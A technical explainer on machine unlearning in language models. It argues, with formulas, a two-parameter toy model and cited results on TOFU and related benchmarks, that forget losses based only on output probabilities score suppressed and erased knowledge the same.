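# Why output-likelihood forget losses cannot tell suppression from erasure

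## What forget losses measure and what they are meant to achieve

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose part of what it learned from its training data, without retraining it from scratch. The name goes back to a 2015 paper by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) recount in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that most of the early work responded to privacy law, in particular the European "right to be forgotten". With large language models, developers may also want to remove copyrighted books, or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Deleting the text and retraining would be the direct remedy, but a full training run is too expensive to repeat for every request. Most methods therefore train the finished model a little further with a new loss function, the quantity that training reduces.

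The forgetting term in many of these loss functions depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the text it is supposed to forget. Knowing where those probabilities come from helps explain what such a loss can measure.

### From a prompt to a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, write this computation as a short chain. The context $C$ is the prompt plus whatever part of the answer already exists. The layers of the network turn $C$ into a hidden representation $R$, a vector of $d$ numbers. (Every layer produces such a vector; $R$ is the last.) A final linear step turns $R$ into logits, one score for each of the $n$ tokens in the vocabulary:

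$$V = WR + b$$

Here $W$ is a table of $n \times d$ weights and $b$ a list of $n$ constants. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, so that token $i$ comes next with probability

$$P(i \mid C) = \frac{\exp(V_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(V_j)}$$

Only differences between logits matter here. Adding the same constant to all of them changes no probability.

An answer usually runs to several tokens. Its probability is the product of the token probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum:

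$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the whole answer has probability 0.36 and log-probability about −1.02. Ordinary training raises this log-probability on the training texts by minimizing its negative. The log-probability is a sum over tokens, and long answers add more negative terms than short ones, so researchers often divide the sum by $|y|$.

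### The model that never saw the data

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU*, now a standard test bed for forgetting. They had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictional authors, each with 20 questions and answers, starting from attributes such as birthplace, birth year and parents' professions. They trained existing language models on all 200 profiles. The task is to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, the experimenter knows exactly where the model got each fact.

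The forget set, $D_f$, contains the profiles the model should forget. The retain set, $D_r$, contains the rest, and the model should answer questions about these as before. The standard for success is the retrained model, which the same training would have produced from $D_r$ alone. In TOFU, producing this model takes little compute because only the last stage of training has to be repeated.

The formal definition follows from this picture. Training involves chance (the order of the examples, for instance), so one compares distributions over models. Write $\Theta'$ for the model that comes out of unlearning and $\Theta_r$ for the retrained one. In the version given by Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, unlearning is exact if $\Theta'$ and $\Theta_r$ have the same distribution $\mathcal{L}$, and approximate if

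$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_r)\big) \le \tau$$

for some chosen distance and some tolerance $\tau$. A common choice borrows from differential privacy, a framework for limiting what an observer can infer about any one record. It requires, for every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\Theta_r \in S] + \delta$$

and the same with the two models swapped. Small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that an observer can hardly tell which procedure produced the model.

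The definition doesn't specify whether the distance is measured between weights or between behaviour, meaning the outputs on some range of prompts. *Machine Unlearning* (2020), a paper on classifiers, calls the first kind strong unlearning and the second weak, and notes that strong unlearning implies weak unlearning. That implication holds for exact equality. When the models only have to be close, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, closeness in weights doesn't guarantee closeness in behaviour, or vice versa. Their smallest example is a model that computes $a \cdot b \cdot x$. Changing $b$ by a tiny $\delta$ shifts the output by $a\delta x$, which is large whenever $a$ is large. Conversely, big networks have many settings of the weights that give the same outputs on every test input, so matching behaviour is weak evidence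 that two models match internally.

The retrained model may also answer some questions about the forget set correctly because it generalizes from other data, and on this definition a properly unlearned model should answer them too. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports results on MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and books. On questions about the news articles to be forgotten, the original model scored 62.9 for overlap with the correct answers, and the retrained model still scored 33.3. The simplest forgetting method reduced the score to zero, far below the retrained model's.

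For a model trained on a large part of the web, nobody has a version retrained without the forget data to compare with. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) therefore states a working goal that the model should no longer memorize the forget content and should preserve everything else. This goal is far easier to turn into a training loss, but unlike a comparison with the retrained model, it doesn't define how much the model should forget.

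### Four losses

Gradient ascent (GA) is the plainest of the methods. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed it for language models in the form of a sign change: take the ordinary training objective and negate it on the text to be forgotten. The loss to minimize becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

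where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the question-answer pairs in the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, give the usual rationale. The original model came from pushing the prediction loss down on $D_f$ and $D_r$ together, so pushing it back up on $D_f$ should roughly undo that part of the training. This is a heuristic. Climbing from the point where training ended need not retrace the route that training took.

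Gradient ascent by itself also damages answers that have nothing to do with the forget set. Gradient difference, which Maini and colleagues credit to Liu and co-authors (2022), adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The number $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much weight the retain set gets; Maini and colleagues use 1.

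Both losses have the same defect. As a probability goes to zero its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so there is always something to gain by making an already improbable answer more improbable still, and training can continue until the model produces gibberish. Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to put a floor under the loss. They started from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and kept only the rejected half:

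$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model before unlearning, not the retrained one, and $\beta > 0$ controls how sharply the loss levels off. With $\beta = 1$, the loss on a single answer starts at $2 \log 2$, about 1.39, because both models assign it the same probability. Once the answer's probability has fallen by a factor of a hundred, the loss is about 0.02, and another hundredfold drop lowers the loss by less than that. Under gradient ascent, each hundredfold drop lowers the loss by about 4.6. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the levelling-off disappears and the gradient of NPO becomes that of GA.

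In the TOFU task of forgetting 10 percent of the authors, Zhang and colleagues found that NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed the benchmark's test of forgetting while keeping the model largely useful. For each forget question, the test computes the ratio of the probability of wrong answers to the probability of a paraphrased right one. It then uses a statistical test to check whether these ratios are distributed as they are in the retrained model. The retrained model is the proper reference, but the test compares only output probabilities.

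Fan and colleagues objected to NPO's use of the original model as a yardstick. An answer that the original model only half knew gets pushed down relative to its own starting point, just like one it knew by heart, although there is less to forget. When they split TOFU's 5 percent forget set by answer length, NPO scored 0.81 on the test of forgetting (where 1 is best) for the longer half and 0.58 for the shorter half. Their replacement, SimNPO, drops the reference model and divides by length:

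$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimNPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\gamma \ge 0$ is a margin that requires extra suppression. Fan and colleagues normally set it to 0. With a retain term added, SimNPO scored 0.99 on the full 5 percent task, compared with 0.79 for NPO. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) still includes SimNPO among the methods it tests.

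The four formulas have different lower bounds and reference points, but in each of them the weights $\theta$ affect the forget term only through the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ of the forget answers. This makes all four output-likelihood forget losses. Reisizadeh and colleagues use this property to distinguish them from methods such as RMU, which act on hidden representations.

### What the word promises

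Researchers disagree about whether lowering that probability counts as "unlearning". Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, judged by comparison with a model retrained without that data. They classify GA and NPO as "output likelihood suppression". They point out that such a loss measures success by how improbable particular annotated strings become, while the model may still express the same knowledge in other words or keep an ability it developed from that knowledge. Suppose a developer trained a model without permission on another company's worked mathematical solutions and must now remove them. If the model then fails on those exact problems, it passes the usual check, even if it is still better at mathematics because it was trained on them. Yoon and colleagues also observe that several later papers use TOFU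 without its retrained model and count failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting.

In contrast to Yoon and colleagues, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in the survey *SoK*, class GA and NPO as "removal-intended" and RMU as "suppression-intended". Both groups sort methods by intent, so they disagree about what GA and NPO are for. Ren and colleagues start from the idea behind gradient ascent, which is to reverse the training. Yoon and colleagues think the aim is to make certain outputs less likely, and add that the methods work mainly on output distributions. The two groups are closer on the methods' effect, since Ren and colleagues also discuss findings that many removal methods may in practice behave like suppression. If Ren and colleagues are right about the aim, GA and NPO are meant to remove knowledge but use a forget loss that depends only on outputs.

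Triantafillou and colleagues use "unlearning" for removing a whole capability when the forget set is only a sample of the relevant training data. For example, the forget set might contain a few dozen of the training texts on dangerous virology. The reference is then a model trained without any dangerous virology, including texts outside the forget set. They use "untraining" for the narrower goal of matching a model retrained without the forget set. This reverses the vocabulary of Yoon and colleagues, though both groups judge success against a retrained model. The two goals coincide when the forget set contains every relevant training example, as it does for an invented author in TOFU.

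Alkhatib and colleagues reject the retrained model as a reference. They would rather have a model that saw a person's data but comes with a statistical guarantee against revealing private facts about them than one that never saw the data but may still reveal such facts. This position is strong for a service whose owner controls every query, and Yoon and colleagues concede that not answering is often enough when exposure is the only risk. It is much weaker once other people can download the weights and train them further, because a guarantee about the deployed model's outputs does not cover the models that result.

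### Suppression and erasure

One of TOFU's forget questions, reprinted in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025), concerns Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, a fictitious author born in Kuwait City in 1956. A model asked for this author's birthplace might answer "Kuwait City" before unlearning and "Lisbon" afterwards, with the probability of "Kuwait City" reduced to one in a thousand.

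Two different models could produce that answer. In one, the early layers still connect the name with the city, but a change in later layers keeps the connection from reaching the output. This is suppression, and someone could still recover the knowledge. In the other, the connection itself is gone, which is erasure.

Erasure is judged here against the retrained model, not against a standard of zero knowledge. In the example, the surname hints at Kuwait, so a model that never saw the profile might well guess the country. Someone might train a probe, a small separate model, to read the birthplace from the unlearned model's hidden representations, or might briefly train the unlearned model on related text to see whether the answer comes back (relearning). If the knowledge has been erased, both methods should recover no more from the unlearned model than from the retrained one.

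Can a loss computed only from the probabilities of forget-set text distinguish these two models? If not, what would have to be added to it so that training favours the model in which the knowledge is gone?

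## Why every output-blocking solution gets the same score

A forget loss that depends only on output probabilities gives suppression and erasure the same score when both produce the same probabilities.

1. The forget loss is a function of the probabilities that the model assigns to the forget answers. In symbols, $\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) = F(p_1, \dots, p_m)$, where $p_i = \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ and $m$ is the number of question-answer pairs in the forget set. NPO also uses the original model's probabilities, but these stay constant during training.
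2. If two models assign the same probability to every forget answer, $F$ has the same inputs for both, so the two models have the same loss.
3. For some model that has lost the knowledge, there is another that still holds it, blocks it, and assigns the same probabilities.
4. The loss therefore has the same value for both models and cannot rank one above the other.

Steps 1 and 2 follow from the definition of an output-likelihood forget loss. Step 3 is a claim about neural networks, and a simple construction proves it. We start with a model that never saw the profile of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti and add neurons to its early layers. We choose their incoming weights so that they compute the author's birthplace from the name, and set their outgoing weights to zero. The enlarged model gives the same outputs as before on every prompt. But a probe can read the birthplace from the new neurons, and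 giving them suitable outgoing weights would make the model output it.

Nobody trains models this way, so the construction proves only that ties exist. Here and in the examples below, the test for suppression is the model's construction. A model still holds the knowledge if the part that stores it is still in place.

### A model with two numbers

A toy model with two adjustable numbers makes the tie easy to calculate. The stored strength $k$ measures how firmly the model links the author's name with "Kuwait City". The suppressor $s$, which never goes below 0, counteracts that link before it reaches the output. Together they set the log-odds of the answer:

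$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = k - s - 4$$

The constant $-4$ represents not knowing the answer. When nothing is stored or suppressed, it gives the answer a probability of 0.018, which stands for the retrained model's guess.

| Model | $k$ | $s$ | Probability $p$ | $\log p$ | NPO loss ($\beta = 1$) | $p$ if someone resets $s$ to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 0 | 0.982 | −0.018 | 1.386 | 0.982 |
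| Erased | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | −4.018 | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| Mixed | 4 | 4 | 0.018 | −4.018 | 0.036 | 0.500 |
| Suppressed | 8 | 8 | 0.018 | −4.018 | 0.036 | 0.982 |

The GA loss on this one answer is $\log p$, so GA also gives the erased, mixed and suppressed models the same score. Both losses depend on $k$ and $s$ only through $k - s$. A model with $k = 80$ and $s = 80$ would get the same score as the erased one.

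A suppressed model can even score better than an erased one. With $k = 8$ and $s = 12$, the suppressed model's log-probability is about −8.0, compared with −4.018 for the erased model. The GA, NPO and SimNPO losses all decrease as the probability decreases, even when it is already below the erased model's.

Two models tie if they agree on the probability of every forget answer, but they can also tie when those probabilities differ, because the loss averages over the forget set. The loss also ignores how each model distributes the remaining probability among other answers. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) compared several methods for making a small handwritten-digit classifier forget one class. Even when the forget loss matched the retrained model's, the methods differed widely in their output distributions and in how often they still recognized the forgotten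 class. A more detailed output loss could detect those differences, but it could not separate the suppressed and erased models in the table, because their outputs are the same.

### Blocked models that people have built

*Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, by Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), describes a method that leaves the large model untouched and trains a small one to correct its outputs. The combined logits are

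$$\ell = \ell_M + \alpha\,(\ell_{M_o'} - \ell_{M_o})$$

where $M$ is the large model, $M_o$ is a small model that also stays fixed, and $M_o'$ is a copy of $M_o$ that training changes. As *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) points out, this method applies the usual forget and retain losses directly to the combined output. The large model still contains everything it knew, and removing the correction restores its original answers.

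Huang and colleagues used GA to make such a combination forget 10 TOFU authors. The average probability of the forget answers fell from 98.3 percent to 15.2 percent, exactly the average for the retrained model, though the probabilities did not match answer by answer. The average probability of the retain answers also fell, to 26.1 percent, compared with 97.7 percent for the retrained model.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, built a more direct block. They taught small open models made-up facts and then subtracted 10 from the logits of the forget answers, which corresponds to $s = 10$ with $k$ unchanged in the two-number model. They then ran a series of output-only tests, including questions worded in ways that no training loss had used. The blocked model passed all of them in 12 of 45 combinations of model and random seed. The same penalty was used every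 time, and it succeeded when it happened to bring the answers close to the retrained model's level. Tuning the penalty to each model could presumably succeed more often.

Training can also produce a suppressor. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies small networks that detect which attributes an input has. Training keeps the encoder, which computes the hidden representation, fixed and reduces the output for one attribute by changing only the decoder and its bias, a constant added to the output. The recovery test then changes only that bias. To count as recovered, the output must distinguish inputs that have the attribute from those that don't, not just rise. Where the suppressed output still distinguishes them, the bias plays much the same role as $s$.

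Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, did something similar with two language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B. Kaleem taught them the birth cities of invented people, then ran NPO with a retain loss while keeping the lower layers fixed. Those layers compute exactly what they did before, so they still encode the cities. On questions about the people to be forgotten, the suppressed models named the right city about as rarely as a model that had never learned it. Kaleem scored how well each test separated the two kinds of model, with 0.5 meaning not at all, and got 0.52 to 0.55 on the original questions and 0.51 to 0.58 on reworded ones.

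The log-probabilities, however, differed sharply. On Qwen3, the correct city had an average log-probability of −11.4 in the never-taught model and about −70 in the suppressed ones. Training had made the answers far less likely than they would be in a model that never learned them, as with $s = 12$ above. Someone who has a never-taught model for comparison can therefore detect excessive blocking from outputs alone. The forget loss doesn't include this comparison, and it keeps falling as the answers become less likely.

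### How an output layer can hide information

The hidden representation can also carry information that doesn't affect the language model's output probabilities, because softmax, the last step, cancels any change to the representation that adds the same amount to every logit.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, a hidden state of two numbers, and an output matrix $W$ with rows $(1, 2)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(-1, 2)$, with no constants added. The hidden state $(0, 5)$ gives all three tokens a logit of 10, and $(0, -5)$ gives them all a logit of −10. Softmax turns both into probabilities of one third each. If the model sets the second coordinate to $+5$ for "born in Kuwait City" and $-5$ for "born elsewhere", that coordinate reveals the answer, but no loss computed from the output probabilities can depend on it.

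Reisizadeh and colleagues state a more general version of this idea as a theorem. It uses mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $B$ reduces the uncertainty about $A$. Let $S$ be the sensitive content of the correct response and $Z$ the next token that the model outputs. As before, $C$ is the context and $R$ the last hidden representation. A direction $v$ of length 1 is $\varepsilon$-insensitive if moving along it changes all logits by nearly the same amount:

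$$\inf_{c}\, \lVert Wv - c\mathbf{1} \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, and the double bars stand for the largest absolute entry. In the example, $v = (0, 1)$ has $\varepsilon = 0$. Next, Reisizadeh and colleagues split the representation into parts:

$$R = r_0 + (\mu_S + \zeta)\,v + \xi$$

The vector $r_0$ is the average representation, $\mu_S$ is the average displacement along $v$ for a given $S$, $\zeta$ is the remaining variation along $v$, and $\xi$ is everything perpendicular to $v$. Theorem 1 assumes that $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are independent of $C$ and $S$, and that $\zeta$ is Gaussian with variance $\tau^2$. It concludes that

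$$\text{(a)}\quad I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{\mathsf{N}(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{(b)}\quad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

where $\mathsf{N}$ is the entropy power, a measure of how spread out a continuous quantity is. Reisizadeh and colleagues infer that with $\varepsilon = 0$ the output can reveal nothing about $S$ while the hidden representation contains any amount of information about it.

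Bound (b) is true but trivial. The model computes $R$ from $C$ alone, so once $C$ is known, the only remaining uncertainty in $Z$ comes from the random draw of a token. Knowing $S$ doesn't help predict that draw, so $I(S;Z \mid C)$ is zero for every output matrix, including that of the original model, which answers "Kuwait City" with a probability of 0.982. A value of zero therefore cannot show that a model's outputs conceal the answer.

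The assumptions also conflict with the setup. Because $R$ is a function of $C$, both $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are functions of $C$ and $S$. A function of $C$ and $S$ that is also independent of them must be constant, but a Gaussian variable with positive variance is not constant. Separately, bound (a) reduces to $I(S;R) \ge 0$, which holds for any two quantities. This is because responses are strings of tokens, so $S$, which depends only on the response, can take at most countably many values. The same is true of $\mu_S$, so its entropy power is zero.

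Removing $C$ repairs the output bound. If $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are independent of $S$ alone, the same proof gives $I(S;Z) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$, which limits what the output reveals about $S$. This requires the strong assumption that the representation contains information about $S$ only along $v$.

The direct softmax argument needs none of this. If $Wv = c\mathbf{1}$, then for any number $a$

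$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W(R + av) + b\big) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(WR + b + ac\mathbf{1}\big) = \mathrm{softmax}(WR + b)$$

A model can therefore store information in $a$ without changing any output probability. If the cancellation is only approximate, a lemma in the same paper shows that the change in the output distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 a^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $a = 10$, that is 0.00005. This proves that an output layer with such a direction can hide information, but not that any unlearning method puts information there. Reisizadeh and colleagues test actual methods by probing the hidden representations of the models they produce.

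### Whether real models have such directions

Exact cancellation requires $v$ to be perpendicular to every difference between two rows of $W$. In the three-token example, all those differences point along the first coordinate, so $v$ can point along the second. A small change to $W$ can break this. If the last row becomes $(-1, 2.1)$, no direction cancels exactly, and the third token's probability is 0.45 for the state $(0, 5)$ but 0.23 for $(0, -5)$.

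With $n$ tokens in the vocabulary, there are at most $n - 1$ independent differences between rows. If $n$ is no larger than the hidden size $d$, these differences cannot span all $d$ dimensions, so at least one direction must cancel. If $n$ is larger than $d$, there may be no such direction. The smallest GPT-2 model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a hidden size of 768, so an exactly cancelled direction would be very unlikely.

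*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theorem about models that satisfy a "diversity condition", which excludes cancelled directions and is easily met with large vocabularies. If two such models have identical output distributions on every input, the last hidden representation of one is an invertible linear transformation of the other's. Linear probes can therefore read the same facts from both, which makes perfect hiding in the last representation impossible.

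That result is of little use for a forget loss, which covers a small set of prompts and not every input. Nielsen and colleagues prove that near-equal outputs aren't enough either, because two models can have an arbitrarily small average KL divergence while their representations remain far from any linear relation. The theorem also concerns only the last representation, whereas the added neurons with zero outgoing weights sit in earlier layers and leave the outputs unchanged on every input.

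Trained models do have approximately cancelled directions. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) examines the singular values of GPT-2's output matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix responds to each of 768 perpendicular directions. The values drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th, so about a dozen directions have almost no direct effect on the logits. Some neurons write almost exclusively to these directions.

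Even directions that the output layer nearly cancels can affect the model's predictions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that removing certain features from such directions changed how spread out the predictions were much more than removing random features did. This is probably because a normalization step divides the whole vector by its overall size before the output layer, so a large component in a nearly cancelled direction shrinks all the others. Neither paper is about unlearning, and suppression doesn't depend on such directions. In Kaleem's models, the cities remain in the lower layers, but the later layers no longer turn them into answers.

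### Repairs that score more outputs

Making the loss cover more of the model's outputs can rule out particular kinds of block, but the four steps apply again to the larger set.

A retain loss penalizes a block that is too broad. Suppose in the two-number model a retained fact also has $k = 8$ and the same suppressor acts on both facts. Setting $s = 8$ lowers the retained answer's probability from 0.982 to 0.018 and raises its loss from 0.018 to 4.018, so erasing the one fact scores better than blocking both. But a suppressor that acts only on the forget author doesn't raise the retain loss. Kaleem's suppressed versions of GPT-2 still answered at least 98 percent of the retained questions correctly.

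Adding a retain loss does not make the retrained model the target either. For linear regression, Zhao and colleagues derived the exact minimizer of the combined loss, in which the forget term has weight $\rho$. In general, it differs from the retrained model by an amount that depends on $\rho$ and on the retrained model's errors on the forget data. The difference is zero if $\rho = 0$, but then the loss has no forget term.

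Other methods train the model toward a specific target instead of only making the answer unlikely. One target is a uniform distribution over all tokens. The three-token example already meets it, since each token has a probability of one third, but the second coordinate still holds the answer. Another target is a refusal such as "I don't have that information". Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on refusals until its responses overlapped with the correct answers about as little as the retrained model's did. The original answers still had an average probability of 92.5 percent, compared with 98.3 percent before unlearning and 15.2 percent for the retrained model. This is probably because a refusal only requires a different opening, so the rest of the old answer can remain as probable as before once its first few words are given.

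Training a model to refuse or to give every token the same probability also moves it away from the retrained model, which does neither. Yoon and colleagues warn that benchmarks without the retrained model favour methods designed to block answers.

Paraphrasing the forget set addresses a common weakness. Yang and Yeung found that most models trained with GA, NPO or a related output-based method still held the facts when asked in wordings the loss did not cover, and their test excluded 77 to 87 percent of such models as a result. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a similar dependence on wording when they trained unlearned models further. They used GA, NPO and a third method to make a model forget 10 TOFU authors, then tried to recover the authors' full names. Training on questions about different authors in the same form, such as "What is the full name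 of the author born in Taipei?", was more effective than training on other questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of GA, the similarly worded questions restored forgotten names within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors recovered nothing.

Their remedy, syntactic diversification, rewrites the forget questions in many sentence structures before unlearning. They report that it reduces this kind of recovery, speeds up forgetting and does less damage to the model's other abilities.

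The two-number model shows why this helps and when it stops helping. Suppose $k = 8$ and a suppressor of 8 acts on only one of two wordings. The second wording still gives the answer a probability of 0.982, and the average NPO loss is 0.711, compared with 0.036 for the erased model, so erasure now scores better than this narrow block. But adding a suppressor of 8 on the second wording brings the loss down to 0.036 as well, with $k$ unchanged. Yang and Yeung's penalty works in the same way, because it acts on the answer's tokens however someone phrases the question. They also built a "router" that sends any prompt containing a forgotten name to a model that never learned the facts, and all other prompts to the model that did. Their screen for remaining knowledge passed the router in 10 of 45 cases and rejected it in the other 35, because its responses to forgotten and to unfamiliar names came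 from two different models and showed inconsistent shifts.

Probabilities must sum to one, so any probability lost by the answer to be forgotten goes to other responses. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* that much of it goes to responses that were already likely, which often mean the same thing. In one example, the answer to be forgotten was that the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". NPO reduced its probability score from 0.98 to 0.06, and the model then responded, "She mainly writes in English."

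Li and colleagues therefore penalize the likely alternatives as well. Their token-level method, BS-T, replaces the single target token $y_i$ with a mixture

$$t_i = (1 - \lambda)\,e_{y_i} + \lambda\, q_i$$

Here $e_{y_i}$ puts all the weight on $y_i$, and $q_i$ is the model's distribution over its $k$ most likely tokens, rescaled to sum to one. (This $k$ is a count, unrelated to the stored strength.) Training lowers the log-probability of every token in proportion to its weight in $t_i$. The sequence-level method, BS-S, samples whole responses that have high probability under the model and adds them to the forget set. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained to forget 10 percent of the TOFU authors, BS-S reached 0.61 on a combined score for forgetting and usefulness, compared with 0.58 for NPO and 0.64 for the retrained model. With Llama 3.1 8B the scores were closer together, at 0.64 for BS-S, 0.63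 for NPO and 0.65 for the retrained model.

These penalties address a real failure, because a model that rephrases the secret still reveals it. But both the mixture $q_i$ and the sampled responses come from the model's output distribution. If a suppressed and an erased model have the same distribution over responses to the forget prompts, they have the same $q_i$ and the same chance of producing each sample, so their expected loss is the same. A loss that compared the model's full output distribution with a retrained model's would also give them equal scores.

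### Where training ends up

An output-likelihood loss gives suppression and erasure the same score when their outputs agree, but this doesn't mean that training on such a loss always suppresses. Retraining on the retain set is a counterexample. It minimizes a loss computed only from output probabilities, yet the resulting model has no blocked knowledge of the forget data, because training started from weights that never contained that knowledge.

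Unlearning starts from the original model, at $k = 8$ and $s = 0$. Every point with $k = s$ gives an NPO loss of 0.036, from complete erasure at $(0, 0)$ to pure suppression at $(8, 8)$. How much each update changes $k$ and $s$ determines which of these points training reaches.

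## What the gradient tells the weights, and when it stops

The path gradient descent takes from the original model determines which of the tied solutions unlearning reaches. At each step, gradient descent changes every weight in proportion to how much a small change in that weight would change the loss.

### From the output error to the weights

The chain rule splits the gradient for one answer token into two factors:

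$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = J^\top g, \qquad g = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial V}, \qquad J = \frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta}$$

The error $g$ has one entry per token in the vocabulary and gives the loss's response to each logit. The matrix $J$ gives each logit's response to each weight. For the GA loss on a target token $y$, the error is

$$g_i = \mathbf{1}[i = y] - P(i \mid C)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i = y]$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. This depends only on the predicted probabilities and on which token is the target. A suppressed and an erased model with the same probabilities therefore get the same error, and nothing in it reports what either one still stores.

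The current weights determine $J$, so stored knowledge does affect the update. But $J$ only distributes the error among the weights, and it has no term that favours removing a fact over blocking it. In the two-number model, the erased model at $(0, 0)$ and the suppressed one at $(8, 8)$ get identical updates, which lower $k$ a little and raise $s$ by the same amount.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use this split to work out how a training step on one prompt changes the predictions on another. They also describe a side effect of pushing an answer down, which they call the squeezing effect. The probability collects on whatever was already most likely, and the effect is strongest when the answer being pushed down is already improbable. They suggest that this can make a model repeat the same phrases. For example, suppose a model gives three single-token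 answers, "Kuwait City", "Doha" and "Lisbon", probabilities of 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09. GA lowers the first logit in proportion to 0.99 and raises the other two in proportion to 0.90 and 0.09. If one step changes the logits by exactly these amounts, "Doha" rises to 0.956 and "Lisbon" falls to 0.043, although its logit went up.

### A push that does not fade

For the answer's own logit, the GA error is $1 - p$. In the original two-number model, $p = 0.982$, so the error is 0.018. When $p$ has fallen to 0.018, the retrained model's probability, the error is 0.982. GA is therefore about 55 times as strong at the point where it should stop as it was at the start.

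*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes excessive forgetting to the factor $1/p$ in $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, which grows as the answer becomes less likely. But softmax gives $\partial p / \partial V_y = p(1-p)$, where $V_y$ is the answer token's logit, and the $p$ here cancels the $1/p$. The gradient on the logit is therefore $1-p$, which never exceeds 1 but approaches it as $p$ goes to zero. The paper proposes weighted gradient ascent, which multiplies each token's term by $p^\alpha$, so the gradient on the logit becomes $p^\alpha(1-p)$ and goes to zero with $p$. The paper describes this effect as a form of early stopping.

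In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used plain GA to train Llama-2-7B-chat to forget TOFU authors. When the task was to forget 1 percent of the authors, GA's forgetting score peaked at the sixth gradient step and then declined sharply. On the larger tasks, the score peaked below the level they counted as meaningful and then fell to almost nothing. The scores fell because GA had overshot the retrained model. The model's general usefulness also quickly dropped to zero and it began to produce gibberish, which they called catastrophic collapse.

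*Stable Forgetting* (2025) analyses GA on a simple feed-forward network. As the answer's probability approaches zero, the gradient at the logits does not vanish, and the weights and gradients can grow without bound.

A retain term offers less protection than one might expect, because the strength of its push is also one minus the probability of the answer it protects. While a retained answer has a probability of 0.982, the retain term pushes with a strength of 0.018 against GA's 0.982. If a weight affects both answers equally and the two terms have equal weight in the loss, the two pushes balance only once the retained answer is as improbable as the forgotten one.

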